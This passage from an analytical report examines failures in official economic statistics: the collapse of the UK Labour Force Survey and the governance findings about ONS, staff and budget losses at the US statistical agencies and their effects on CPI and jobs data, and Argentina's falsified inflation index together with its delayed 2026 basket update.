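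According to ONS, the survey had too few employees in 2019, too many from mid-2020 to the end of 2021, and then too few again. Because the size and direction of the error changed, it distorted the trend, making employment look too high during the pandemic and too low afterward. The recovery in jobs was therefore stronger than the published figures showed, and the rise in inactivity after the pandemic may have been smaller.

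Unemployment changed much less because most of the correction fell on inactive people, who far outnumber the unemployed. If three-quarters of working-age people have jobs, adding 0.8 points to the employment rate shrinks the group without jobs by about 3 percent. Reducing the number of unemployed people by the same 3 percent lowers an unemployment rate of 4.5 percent by less than 0.2 points.

The researchers present the work as a proof of concept, not a revision of the official series. Their correction is smaller than one by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, partly because linking individual records let them account for differences in how the two sources define an employee.

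The survey's weakness also distorted productivity figures. ONS used to calculate output per hour from the hours that survey respondents said they worked, which overstated average hours by a growing amount. Taylor (2026), in *Introducing our improved measure of productivity*, reports that a new method combining several sources raises average productivity growth between 2009 and 2019 from 0.7 to 1.3 percent a year. Output per hour therefore rose by about 14 percent over the decade instead of 7. British productivity did slow sharply after the 2008 financial crisis, but governments spent years trying to solve a problem that the figures exaggerated. The new measure shows growth of 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. An agency that overstated hours in the same way could miss a good part of any productivity gain from AI.

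### The Devereux review

In 2025 the government asked Sir Robert Devereux, a retired head of a government department, to examine ONS's performance and culture. He interviewed more than 65 people, including most of the senior staff, and met another 150 in groups. Devereux (2025), in *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, concluded that ONS itself had caused most of the well-known problems with economic statistics.

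Devereux found that ONS's leaders had put new projects ahead of the routine work of producing core statistics. In its 2021 budget settlement, the agency secured nearly £400 million for three programs. The largest, a £178 million service for linking government data, produced some impressive research but brought very little benefit for its cost, and few analysts elsewhere in government used it. Meanwhile, the teams producing trade and price statistics relied on old software. Staff reported the risk in the trade system, but nobody acted on it before it caused an error.

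The same budgeting harmed the Labour Force Survey. After underspending in 2021–22, ONS let some departments plan to spend more than their budgets the next year, expecting them to underspend again. They did not, and ONS had to make cuts everywhere, including in household surveys, which had not overspent. With too few interviewers, it dropped the survey's extra addresses, known as the "COVID boost", in July 2023, and the survey failed almost at once.

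That sequence convincingly explains the timing of the collapse, but the cut can explain only part of it. The cut applied only to new households, which supply a little over a quarter of all interviews, so in its first three months it should have reduced interviews by roughly a tenth. By then response had been falling for decades, and the extra addresses had hidden how far it had fallen. Devereux's evidence is stronger on how warnings were handled. Senior managers dismissed people who raised them as lacking accountability, and many experienced leaders left.

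ONS reports to the board of the UK Statistics Authority, which Parliament set up under a 2007 law to strengthen the independence of official statistics. This kept ministers away from the figures, but the board did not correct problems in ONS's management in time. Devereux thought the board should probably have stepped in earlier, though he was reluctant to conclude that the system could not work. Parliament's Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee was harsher in *ONS on path to improve reputation but must learn from past failures* (September 2026). It described a "toxic culture" at senior levels and said both the board and the Cabinet Office, the department responsible for ONS, had failed to take appropriate action.

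Sir Ian Diamond, the National Statistician and head of ONS, retired because of ill health while Devereux was still at work. Devereux recommended temporarily splitting the job between an experienced manager to run the agency and a statistician to provide professional leadership. In *Update on the leadership of UK Statistics Authority* (2025), the Cabinet Office accepted this and opened recruitment for the manager. The chair of the board later stepped down too. The new National Statistician, André Loranger, came from the Canadian statistical system and started around the beginning of November 2026. In his first week, he wrote in *Listening, learning and looking to the future* (2026) that both countries have to provide faster and more detailed data while protecting quality and justifying the cost.

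### The replacement survey

ONS was already developing a successor, the Transformed Labour Force Survey, before the old one failed. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Labour Force Survey Transformation* (2026) describes its two parts. The core survey takes about 15 minutes and asks the same households about jobs and hours over time. A larger survey of about 90,000 households a quarter collects social and local information. People answer online where they can, and interviewers telephone or visit some of those who don't.

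ONS has repeatedly delayed the switch to the new survey. In December 2024 it dropped its planned date of mid-2025, and it later aimed for November 2026. In April 2026 it moved the date to 2027, citing limited resources and trouble joining up its systems. By then it had delivered 65 of the 93 improvements to economic statistics planned for the year, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from James Benford* (2026). An assessment in July 2026 confirmed that the new survey was not ready. *The road ahead for the Transformed Labour Force Survey* (McKeown and Lambert, 2026) gives November 2027 as the likely date, if a further assessment in July 2027 goes well.

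Until then ONS has to run both surveys, which McKeown and Lambert say lowers the quality of each and takes resources from other statistics. In May 2026 a planning error left too few telephone interviewers on the old survey for more than five weeks. ONS filled about 4,000 extra gaps with people's answers from the previous quarter. To test the effect, it removed a similar number of these carried-forward cases and reweighted the rest. This lowered the unemployment rate by 0.1 percentage points and raised the employment rate by about 0.2 points, both small changes compared with the survey's usual margin of error.

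The carried-forward answers would matter more in a quarter with heavy job losses. Even without the error, about 14 percent of the people in the dataset in early 2026 had carried-forward answers. Someone who lost a job in March and missed the next interview would still appear as employed, so the survey would be slow to show a sudden wave of layoffs.

The old survey has recovered a good deal. After ONS raised its payments to respondents, hired interviewers and went back to sampling 155 percent of the pre-pandemic number of new addresses, the dataset reached about 80,000 people in early 2026, close to its size in 2019. But ONS achieved this partly by asking more households. The response rate in Great Britain was only 25 percent, compared with 39 percent in 2019, according to City AM's *New labour force survey could be delayed to 2027 amid falling participation*. Estimates of employment and inactivity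 are as precise as before the pandemic, but estimates of unemployment are less precise. The payroll test found little bias in 2025, which is better evidence of recovery than the sample size.

Because the repaired survey reaches more working people, employment appears to grow even if nobody has found a job. According to EconoTimes' *UK Survey Improvements Likely Raised Employment Growth Estimates Temporarily* (2026), the survey's figures for the three months to August 2026 show 314,000 more employees than a year earlier, while the payroll records show 92,000 fewer. ONS thinks the improvements probably account for some of the survey's growth and recommends using the payroll data for changes in employment. In November the official unemployment rate fell to 4.6 percent, although the number of people claiming unemployment-related benefits had risen and payrolls had shrunk by 32,000 over the same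 three months. Curtis points out that ministers take the blame or credit for changes in unemployment that may not have happened.

In September 2026 the CfM-NIESR Survey's *The Quality and Usefulness of ONS Statistics* asked a panel of economists how much they trusted various ONS figures as a basis for policy, and 18 replied. Half had low or very low confidence in the labor market statistics, and three-fifths named them as the most important to improve. ONS has decided not to seek accreditation for the old survey again and to concentrate on getting the new one accredited. Its remaining problems include the industry and occupation codes, which are harder to get right when people describe their own jobs online. Researchers will need accurate occupation codes to track employment in the British jobs most exposed to AI.

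## Budget and staff losses at the US agencies

The US agencies' budgets have gradually lost purchasing power since 2009, and the agencies later lost about a fifth of their staff in under two years. Britain's ONS, by contrast, damaged its household survey with one hurried cut. The main US figures have so far held up better than Britain's, although some data for October 2025 are permanently missing.

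### Budgets, staff and vacancies

The fullest count of budget and staff losses is in *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American Statistical Association on the 13 main federal statistical agencies. The table gives its figures for the three agencies that produce most economic statistics. Budgets are in millions of 2009 dollars to adjust for inflation, and fiscal years run from October to September. The Census Bureau's budget figures cover only its regular surveys, because spending on the census held every ten years rises and falls in a cycle.

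| Agency | Budget, fiscal 2009 | Budget, fiscal 2026 | Change | Staff, September 2024 | Staff, July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLS | 597 | 475 | −20.5% | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20.5% |
| Census Bureau | 234 | 213 | −8.7% | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19.3% |
| BEA | 87 | 74 | −15.0% | 473 | 374 | −20.9% |

BLS had lost 17 percent of its purchasing power by 2022, so most of its budget problem predates the current administration. BEA's real budget was slightly above its 2009 level in 2023 but has since lost that small gain.

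The staff losses at all three agencies are recent. The administration dismissed new employees who were still on probation, offered buyouts and ordered people back to the office, while a hiring freeze kept agencies from replacing those who left. The agencies have lost both long-serving experts and younger staff with the newest technical training. White House budget documents show a smaller loss of 10 percent at BEA, but Pierson and colleagues understand that figure to be a cap on posts, not a count of staff.

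Hiring resumed in 2026. BLS and the Census Bureau advertised dozens of jobs that spring, and BEA advertised two in June. The Census Bureau had 82 more employees in July than in June, equal to about 3% of the 2,549 it had lost.

Many senior posts are also empty. On July 1, 2026, 12 of the 36 leadership positions at BLS were vacant, one fewer than in December. The Census Bureau had been without a permanent director since early 2025, and the president had not nominated one. Its chief scientist post was vacant, and temporary appointees ran 18 of its 43 divisions and offices. BEA had filled its leadership posts.

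Congress has given the agencies more money than the White House requested, except for BEA. The next table shows changes from the previous year's budget, not adjusted for inflation, which was about 2.5 percent.

| | BLS | Census Bureau, regular surveys | BEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House request, fiscal 2026 | −8.0% | −12.2% | −5.6% |
| Enacted by Congress, fiscal 2026 | +0.6% | −3% | −6% |
| White House request, fiscal 2027 | −5.7% | −9.4% | +3.6% |

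The increase proposed for BEA in 2027 would not return it to its 2025 budget, even before adjusting for inflation. The White House also wants to move BLS from the Labor Department to the Commerce Department, which already houses BEA and the Census Bureau. Congress had not settled the 2027 budgets when Pierson and colleagues published their figures in late July. The main exception to the cuts is preparation for the 2030 census, which received an 11 percent funding increase from Congress in 2026.

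### Fewer prices in the consumer price index

The losses reduced the price data collected for the consumer price index. The Bureau of Labor Statistics stopped collecting prices in Lincoln, Nebraska, and Provo, Utah, in April 2025 and in Buffalo, New York, in June. It also suspended an average of about 15 percent of the sample in the other 72 areas, according to its *More information on CPI collection reductions* (2025). The Labor Department said it did not have enough people to do the work, as WBHM's *Why inflation data won't include prices from these cities* reported.

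When the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) collects fewer prices, it has to fill gaps with prices from farther away. BLS divides the country into 32 areas and spending into 243 basic items, which makes 7,776 area-item cells, according to the *Consumer Price Index* chapter of its methods handbook. It collects roughly 100,000 prices a month, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Consumer Price Index* (2025). That averages about 13 prices per cell, so a few missing prices can leave a small cell with nothing usable.

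Suppose BLS tracks four loaves of bread in Philadelphia, each priced at $4.00 last month. This month its collectors get only three of the prices, and all three have risen 3 percent. BLS assumes that the fourth loaf also rose 3 percent and enters $4.12. It calls this home-cell imputation because the estimate comes from the same item in the same area.

If the collectors get none of the four prices, BLS uses different-cell imputation, which Apollo's *Significant increase in the share of alternate estimation in the CPI* (2025) defines as borrowing from the same item in other areas or from related items in the same area. If bread rose only 1 percent in other cities, BLS enters $4.04 for each loaf in Philadelphia. If the true price there is $4.12, the index misses two-thirds of the increase. When collectors return the next month and find bread still at $4.12, BLS compares that with $4.04 and records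 the remaining 2 percent a month late. If BLS has nothing suitable to borrow from, it carries last month's $4.00 forward.

Most errors of this kind therefore affect when the index records a price change, and they disappear once collectors return. They are largest when an item's price is moving differently from the prices of related items. If AI made one service much cheaper while the prices of related services held steady, using those prices to estimate the missing one would delay the fall in the index.

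Different-cell imputation supplied 9 percent of imputed prices in February 2025, 32 percent in July and 36 percent in August, the highest share in data going back to 2019, according to Bloomberg Law's *BLS Leans More on Second-Best Option for Filling in CPI Blanks* (2025). BLS described the collection cuts as temporary, but the share has not come down. It was between 37 and 40 percent in every month from December 2025 to October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Imputation source for the commodities and services price survey, percent* (2026). These are shares of imputed prices, not of all prices, so if BLS were imputing a fifth of its prices, a 38 percent share would be less than 8 percent of the total.

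BLS estimated the effect of the cuts by recalculating past inflation without Lincoln, Provo and Buffalo. Between January 2019 and May 2025, the recalculated 12-month rate differed from the published one by less than 0.01 percentage points on average. Rounded to one decimal place, as BLS publishes it, the recalculated rate was the same in 52 of the 77 months, 0.1 points higher in 14 and 0.1 points lower in 11.

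That is reassuring, with two qualifications. First, errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. For the rounded figure to change in a third of months, the typical difference must have been nearer 0.03 points, which is still very small. Second, and more importantly, the exercise removed only three modest-sized cities and did not simulate the much larger loss of 15 percent of the sample everywhere else. If the suspended prices resembled the rest, that loss would widen the margin of error by about 8 percent. BLS did not measure the effect on indexes for particular cities or products, though it says these indexes have become more volatile.

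The rent survey has a larger gap that predates the cuts. *Nonresponse Imputations and Related Measurement Issues in the CPI for Shelter* (Loewenstein, Montag and Verbrugge, 2026), by economists at the Cleveland Fed and BLS, reports that about 40 percent of observations are now missing because of non-response. BLS fills in the missing values using homes with similar rent levels. The paper finds that non-response also depends on other characteristics, so the estimates may be biased. Shelter is the largest component of the CPI, so even a small bias there could matter more than the loss of three cities.

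### The missing month

The federal government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, because Congress had not passed a budget. BLS recalled some staff to finish the September price index, but nobody collected prices in October. Collectors work in three ten-day periods each month, as Transport Topics' *The CPI Might Lie* explains, and cannot go back to see what a shop charged weeks earlier.

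The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* describes how the agency handled the missing October prices. Under its rules, BLS first tries to fill gaps with similar prices from the same month, but there were none for any item or area, so the system carried earlier prices forward. BLS did not publish an overall index for October. For November it compared the new prices with the carried-forward ones, so most of that month's price changes covered two months. In cities where collectors visit only in even months, BLS used August prices until December.

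Collection restarted on November 14, so the November prices came from the second half of the month and may have included more holiday discounts than usual.

Carrying prices forward affected rents for much longer. BLS divides its sample of rented homes into six panels and surveys each panel every six months, one of them in April and October. It converts each panel's six-month rent change into a monthly rate by taking the sixth root. The table shows a panel in which a typical home rented for $2,000 in April 2025 and rents rose about 3 percent over the following year.

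| Month | Rents BLS compares | Recorded monthly change | Change with full data |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $2,000 with $2,000, carried forward from April | 0% | 0.25% |
| November to March | The other five panels, surveyed as usual | 0.25% a month | 0.25% a month |
| April 2026 | $2,060 with $2,000 | 0.49% | 0.25% |

The zero change in October left the rent index about 0.25 percent too low, and the normal changes that followed did not correct it. Measured annual rent inflation was therefore too low for six months. In April, BLS surveyed the panel again and treated a 12-month increase as a six-month one, so it recorded the missing rise all at once.

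In May 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics published a test of the alternatives by two of its staff, Mark Bowman and Craig Brown. They tried four ways to fill in October's changes in rents and in owners' equivalent rent, an estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes. The methods were copying November's change, averaging September's and November's, projecting from the panel's history since 2021, and assigning each home a rise, a fall or no change based on its record.

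| 12-month inflation | Rent, published | Rent, alternatives | Owners' equivalent rent, published | Owners' equivalent rent, alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3.40% | 3.40% | 3.76% | 3.76% |
| October 2025 | 3.02% | 3.27–3.56% | 3.29% | 3.57–3.90% |
| March 2026 | 2.56% | 2.81–3.11% | 3.09% | 3.37–3.69% |
| April 2026 | 2.79% | 2.79–2.81% | 3.29% | 3.28–3.29% |

The published rent index rose 0.49 percent in April, which implies that the panel's rents had risen about 3 percent over the year. If they rose evenly, the missing October change was about 0.25 percent, near the low end of the alternative estimates. Rent inflation appeared to fall by 0.38 points in October, but by these estimates at most a third of that fall was real. Rents and owners' equivalent rent together make up about a third of the overall index, so overall inflation would have been about 0.1 points too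 low from October through March, or up to 0.2 points if the higher estimates are right.

BLS knew that carrying prices forward understates inflation when prices are rising. It said it did so anyway because an untested, last-minute adjustment could have looked like manipulation, its software had been built and tested only for the existing rules, and a change of method normally requires public notice and comment. These are good reasons, especially for an agency whose commissioner the president had fired in August. But the decision left a known error for six months in a figure that the Federal Reserve was watching. BLS could have avoided the dilemma by agreeing on a fallback method in advance, and Bowman and Brown write that the agency may now consider one.

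The Census Bureau also collected no data on household spending in October and November 2025, which left a gap in the data used to set the index's weights. BLS convened expert panels in May 2026 to discuss how to fill it.

### The household survey after the shutdown

BLS never published an unemployment rate for October 2025. Employers could still look up their October payrolls in November, but the household interviews could not be held afterward, as Erika McEntarfer, the dismissed commissioner, explained in Wiseman's *Labor Department won't release full October jobs report due to 43-day shutdown*.

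The November survey was harder than usual to run. Households normally stay in the sample for four months, leave for eight and return for four. Because nobody had interviewed the households due to join in October, a quarter of the November sample was answering for the first time, twice the usual share. First interviews are longer and usually in person. The response rate fell to a record low of 64 percent that month, from an average of 68.4 percent over the previous 12 months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*.

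The smallest change in the unemployment rate that BLS could call statistically significant rose from 0.21 percentage points in September to 0.26 in November. Low response explained little of the increase, raising the margin of error by 4 percent. A temporary change in weighting raised it by 6 percent, and comparing November with September instead of October raised it by 12 percent. BLS returned to its normal weighting in December.

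### Falling response

The long decline in survey response matters more than one bad month. *Federal Statistics* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, shows that response to the household survey fell from 87 to 69 percent between 2015 and 2025, and response to the employer survey fell from 62 to 42 percent. For the survey of job openings, MishTalk's *Hoot of the Day*, a post on a blog critical of the official figures, gives a rate of about 35 percent. That is plausible, since 35 percent of the survey's 21,000 establishments is about 7,400, and the Foundation for American Innovation counted 7,000 to 8,000 replies a month.

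If nothing else changed, the fall in household response would widen the survey's margin of error by about 12 percent. BLS has loosened its precision target to match. The target used to require that a monthly change of 0.2 percentage points in the unemployment rate be statistically significant, and in April 2025 BLS raised that threshold to 0.3 points. In a labor force of about 170 million, this increases the smallest one-month rise in unemployment that the survey must be able to detect from about 340,000 people to about 510,000. Layoffs caused by AI could keep each monthly rise below that level for several months, though the cumulative rise would become detectable sooner than any single monthly change.

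Non-response bias, which made the British figures wrong, is a greater danger than wider margins of error. GAO found several studies showing little bias in the US unemployment rate, but none covers the years after 2021. BLS has assessed the employer survey for bias but has not published the results, because it had trouble linking the survey to more complete records. It has started a new study, and GAO recommended that it publish an assessment.

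BLS and the Census Bureau plan to let households answer survey questions online from 2027, which should cost less and might raise response rates. Officials told GAO that tight funding may delay the change. In 2025 the administration also abolished three committees of outside experts that had regularly advised BLS, and GAO found that BLS had no plan to replace them.

### What the agencies cut and kept

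The agencies have mostly protected their headline figures and cut more detailed ones. BLS will publish state estimates of job openings once a year instead of every month. Smaller samples have also led it to drop employment figures for some narrow industries, such as breakfast cereal manufacturing. Its target for the number of monthly estimates from the employer survey fell from 25,450 in 2020 to 22,900 in 2025. However, it added demographic groups and telework data to the household survey's output.

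In February 2026 BEA stopped regular production of its satellite accounts for tourism, the marine economy, arts and culture, and small business. It had already dropped its account of the digital economy, its closest equivalent to an account of AI. BEA has also launched new products, including price indexes by income group and estimates of the value of household work. The Census Bureau reduced its 2026 field test for the next census from five sites to two, although the census budget grew.

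In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred the Census Bureau and BEA from protecting confidentiality by adding small random changes to their data. The agencies may still withhold figures or combine them into broader groups. Data users worry that they will publish fewer statistics for small areas, where a single large employer can be easy to identify.

Some of BLS's problems began before it lost a fifth of its staff. In June 2026 the Labor Department's inspector general reported that BLS had released price and employment data at improper times in 2024 and still needed more safeguards (Revell 2026, *BLS took steps to fix data release failures*). Release times are fixed because traders can profit from seeing such figures even minutes before everyone else.

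### Sound figures or a delayed failure?

There is a good case that the headline figures are still sound and have only become less precise. All 14 specialists GAO interviewed said the jobs report met users' needs. Twelve considered it accurate enough for policy and business decisions, and the other two were neutral. The Congressional Research Service noted in August 2025 that revisions had not grown noticeably since before the pandemic. This evidence on revisions mostly concerns the jobs figures, because BLS does not routinely revise the unadjusted price index. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at a Crossroads* reported no sign of political meddling in the data or estimates.

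The payroll benchmark is better evidence of how the staff cuts affected accuracy. The revision for March 2025 was 862,000 jobs, but most of the year it covered came before the cuts. BLS's preliminary revision for the year to March 2026, which included the departures and the shutdown, is only 79,000 jobs. BLS also changed its model of business openings and closures in February 2026, which may have made the revision smaller.

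Others expect the damage to appear later. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that opposes the administration's spending cuts, argues in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* that the staff losses are eroding the quality of federal data. In Heckman's *Staffing cuts are leaving federal statistical agencies stretched thin* (2026), experts say that agencies cannot quickly replace the expertise they have lost. An understaffed agency can keep meeting its monthly deadlines by postponing work such as testing new methods, replacing old software and training successors, and these delays do not show in the next release.

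Britain's experience supports this concern, since ONS kept publishing its usual figures until its survey failed. Pierson and colleagues cite an early 2026 survey of more than 500 people who work with US federal data, in which 54 percent reported major effects on their work, from late releases to canceled programs. GAO's specialists were judging only the jobs report, so the survey does not contradict them.

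Agricultural statistics may offer an early example of staff losses affecting data quality. The US farm statistics agency has lost almost 40 percent of its staff. Its final estimate of the 2025 corn harvest area was far from its earlier ones, and response to its March 2026 planting survey fell to a record low of 38 percent. Commentators blamed falling response, staff cuts, the weather and changes in what farmers planted, and nobody has separated these causes.

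If the agencies have only lost precision, their errors should be somewhat larger but still fall on both sides of the truth, whereas a loss of quality should make errors lean in one direction or mistakes take longer to find. The most useful test would link household survey answers since 2021 to tax records, as ONS has done. BLS could test its price estimates by treating some collected prices as missing, estimating them from other cells and comparing the estimates with the real prices. It could also repeat its simulation with the 15 percent cut included and publish the results for individual products.

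Lost expertise should show up in the agencies' operations before it does in the data. Corrections to published figures, mistimed releases and missed deadlines for new systems can all be counted, and the 2024 failures provide a baseline from before the cuts. Pierson and colleagues have begun recruiting volunteers to report changes in the statistics they use. Benchmark revisions need more careful interpretation, because even a weakened agency can produce small ones while the economy is changing slowly. The revision after the next sharp turn in hiring will be a harder test than the one for March 2026.

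## Argentina's falsified inflation index, 2007 to 2015

Argentina's government took control of the consumer price index in January 2007, and official inflation figures were false for almost nine years. Statisticians in Britain and the United States struggled to produce their figures but kept control of them. INDEC, the national statistics institute, produced Argentina's index and is part of the economy ministry.

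Inflation had passed 12 percent in 2006, and subsidies and price controls had failed to bring it down. Cavallo (2021), in *Real Time Inflation Measurement*, notes that officials first tried to find out which shops INDEC sampled. Statistical agencies keep such lists secret because a government that knows the shops can press them to hold down the prices that collectors will see. The government then took over INDEC and fired the staff responsible for the index. GlobalCapital's *ARGENTINA* reports that Graciela Bevacqua, who had run the index, says she lost her job for refusing orders to manipulate the data. Lury and Gross, in *The downs and ups of the consumer price index in Argentina*, trace the public dispute to the first figure after the takeover, which INDEC released on February 5, 2007.

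### Checking the index against supermarket websites

The economist Alberto Cavallo, then at MIT, tested the official figures against prices that supermarkets posted online. From October 2007 to March 2011, his software visited the website of one supermarket in each of five Latin American countries every day and recorded the price of every product on sale, about 21,000 per shop on average (Cavallo 2013, *Online and Official Price Indexes*).

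Cavallo calculated each product's daily price change, took the geometric mean of the changes within each category, such as milk, and weighted the categories as the official index did. He compared the result with the official index for food, drinks and household products.

Online prices might rise faster than prices in shops, so he needed countries whose official figures people trusted more as a comparison. The online averages for Brazil and Colombia were also close to the official ones.

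| Average annual inflation, supermarket goods | Online index | Official index |
|---|---|---|
| Chile | 3.00% | 3.19% |
| Venezuela | 27.43% | 29.38% |
| Argentina | 20.14% | 8.38% |

Over three and a half years, the Argentine online index more than doubled, while the official one rose 35 percent. If both were right, the supermarket's online prices would have ended up about 50 percent higher than its shop prices. But Cavallo compared a small sample of its online and shop prices in January 2009 and found similar inflation in both.

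Prices at a second supermarket, a small online shop for wealthier customers, also rose much faster than the official index. The cost of the 45 foods that INDEC used to measure extreme poverty rose 91 percent online but 31 percent in the official data. When farmers blocked roads in March 2008, the online cost of these foods jumped, while their official cost barely moved.

Cavallo thinks officials probably lowered the index by scaling down the total, which only a handful of people saw, and left the thousands of individual prices alone. Taking a third of each day's online inflation came much closer to the official figures than indexes built from products that INDEC's new managers might have favored. An index of the 597 price-controlled products in his data still showed average inflation far above the official rate, and an index of only the slowest-rising goods in each subcategory did not match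 the official figures either. His explanation is a good guess from the pattern, but he had no evidence from inside INDEC.

The supermarket goods made up a little under half of Argentina's index by weight, so the test could not cover rents or most services. But the gap in those goods was wide enough to discredit the whole index.

### Pressure on rival estimates

Other people had noticed the gap before Cavallo published his paper. In surveys at the end of 2007, Argentines expected inflation of about 30 percent, while the official rate stayed below 10 percent. Expectations are weak evidence on their own, but provincial governments and private economists also found higher inflation in the prices they collected. The national government replied that their samples were small and unrepresentative.

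In February 2011 the government sent several economists letters that imposed large fines and threatened jail if they went on publishing. GlobalCapital reports that the government relied on a law against misleading advertising and accused consultancies of selling false information. Bevacqua, who was by then producing estimates outside INDEC, was among the targets. Most of the economists complied. Seven provinces, which like all the others depended on tax money from the national government, also announced that they would stop publishing their own indexes.

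When The Economist dropped INDEC's inflation figure, it switched to the index of PriceStats, a company in the United States that grew out of Cavallo's project. The government could not stop a foreign company from reading prices on Argentine websites. In an editorial reposted by Artepolítica, the magazine said it had feared that using a provincial statistics office's figures would bring pressure on that office. One Argentine analyst had offered his data on condition that the magazine hide the source and slightly disguise the numbers.

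The government itself seems not to have relied on the official index when it set pay. It raised the minimum wage by about 25 percent in both 2011 and 2012, roughly in line with the online estimates of inflation.

### Bonds, poverty and growth

Some of Argentina's government bonds paid more when the price index rose, so understating the index reduced the debt. If the whole index was understated as much as its supermarket component, an investor who lent 1,000 pesos in October 2007 on a bond whose principal followed the index would have been owed 1,350 pesos by March 2011 instead of 2,000. Economists also suggested that the government used low inflation forecasts to underestimate tax revenue in its budget, which let it avoid sharing the excess revenue with the provinces.

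Cavallo considers these gains negligible compared with the damage and uncertainty that the manipulation caused. He thinks the government more likely meant to hide a temporary rise in inflation, then found the lie increasingly hard to admit. This is plausible, because returning to honest figures would have immediately more than doubled the reported rate.

The false index also distorted other statistics. INDEC counted people as extremely poor if their income could not buy a basic basket of food, so understating the cost of the basket removed people from the count. Cavallo recalculated poverty and growth for early 2011 using online prices.

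| | Official figure | With online prices |
|---|---|---|
| People in extreme poverty | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| People in poverty | 9.9% | 25.9% |
| Real GDP growth, year to March 2011 | 10% | 0.5% |

The growth figure is the roughest of the three because supermarket prices are a poor deflator for a whole economy. Cavallo presents the figure as a lower bound.

Outsiders could also find a clue in the output figures. INDEC's GDP deflator followed the consumer price index closely from 1994 to 2006, but from 2007 it rose considerably faster. According to Cavallo, the government allowed more inflation into the deflator because few people watched it, and because a deflator as low as the price index would have shown real growth of over 10 percent for several years, which nobody would have believed.

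### The IMF's censure

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) requires its members to supply accurate economic data. It found Argentina in breach of this requirement in July 2011, more than four years after the takeover. It issued a formal statement of concern in September 2012 and censured Argentina over its price and GDP data in February 2013 (IMF 2013). The IMF had never censured a member before, according to Gulf News' *IMF censures Argentina over poor economic data*, and Argentina now risked losing its voting rights.

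In December 2013 the IMF gave Argentina until the end of March 2014 to publish a new national price index and revised GDP estimates, according to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina’s deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*. Argentina released the revised GDP figures in time, but the manipulation of the inflation figures lasted until 2015.

Argentina did not substantially repair its statistics until after a new president took office in December 2015. The government declared a "National Statistical Emergency" in 2016 (Daniel and Lanata Briones 2019, *Battles over numbers*). That August the IMF (2016) praised the authorities' "extraordinary efforts" to make the figures accurate, and on November 9 it lifted the censure. This sequence suggests that outside pressure kept attention on the problem, but that the decision to stop falsifying the data depended on who governed Argentina.

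### The London case

The revised GDP figures of March 2014 led to a long dispute over payments on Argentina's GDP-linked securities. After defaulting, Argentina had restructured about $94 billion of debt, and it gave these securities to participating creditors in 2005 and 2010. The Court of Appeal's *Palladian Partners LP & Ors v The Republic of Argentina & Anor* (2024) sets out the terms. For any year in which real GDP was above a level fixed in a table and had grown faster than the table's figures, holders received 5 percent of the excess, up to a total cap. Understating inflation could hurt holders of inflation-linked bonds but help holders of these securities by making growth look stronger.

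The table was in 1993 prices. In March 2014 INDEC switched GDP to 2004 prices, a change called rebasing, partly because the IMF thought the old method overstated output. Measured in 2004 prices, GDP grew 2.93 percent in 2013. The economy ministry kept the table's 3.22 percent growth threshold and announced that it owed nothing for that year.

Four investors sued in London. The contract required Argentina to adjust the table after a rebasing, and they argued that it had to do so every year by this formula:

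adjusted figure = figure in the table × (GDP in new prices ÷ GDP in 1993 prices)

GDP in new prices then appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so a payment is due exactly when GDP in 1993 prices exceeds the figure in the original table. Argentina objected that this tied the securities to an obsolete measure until 2035, and the experts on both sides agreed that no statistical agency had ever maintained old figures in this way. The courts held that the wording was clear. In 2023 the High Court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion, and the UK's Supreme Court refused its final appeal in October 2024, as Bloomberg's *Argentina Rejected by UK Top Court in $1.5 Billion Bond Case* (2024) reported.

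The investors had also accused Argentina of calculating GDP for 2013 in bad faith. The judge never ruled on this because the investors won on the wording, so the case did not establish that anyone had falsified GDP. The evidence did show how much an honest choice of method can matter, since Argentina's growth in 2008 was 6.76 percent in 1993 prices and 3.10 percent in 2004 prices. *La deuda que quedó afuera del programa financiero* (Lippo, 2026) reports that the plan the government published in July 2026 for meeting its debts through the end of its term left out the debt from this case.

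### The delayed basket of 2026

Marco Lavagna resigned as head of INDEC on February 2, 2026, eight days before the agency was due to publish its first figures from an updated price index, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Argentina’s INDEC head steps down amid controversy over new inflation index*. The old index is based on what households bought in 2004, and the new one would use a spending survey from 2017 and 2018. Hours after Lavagna resigned, Economy Minister Luis Caputo postponed the new index until "the disinflation process is fully consolidated". Caputo later acknowledged that he and President Javier Milei had disagreed with Lavagna about the timing, but denied any interference.

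The new index would give more weight to regulated services such as electricity, whose prices analysts expected to rise strongly, according to Fortune's *Argentina's 5 straight months of surging inflation undercount the severity* (2026). The consultancy Qualy estimated that the new index would have shown inflation of 344.3 percent since December 2023, 15.5 points more than the published figure (El Ancasti, *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*). Because prices had more than quadrupled, this puts the price level only about 3.6 percent higher than the official index does. In Cavallo's data, the corresponding gap by 2011 was nearly 50 percent.

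The two episodes therefore differ greatly in how wrong the figures were. There is no evidence that anyone altered prices in 2026, and outsiders can estimate the known error from using a 20-year-old basket. But the government overruled its statisticians on when to publish a method that had been ready for over a year, according to the American Statistical Association's *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026). In September the president's spokesman conceded that the index needed updating but ruled out an update because an election year was near, according to Ámbito's *INDEC*. The National Academies give delaying a release around an election as an example of undue influence.

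Milei has also begun to dispute other figures. INDEC reported that economic activity fell 2.9 percent from June to July 2026, and he said the official indicators "measure badly", according to Política Argentina's *Los cuestionamientos de Milei al INDEC reavivan los temores por la autonomía* (2026). INDEC still had not introduced the new basket as of early December.

### Could outsiders check output or jobs?

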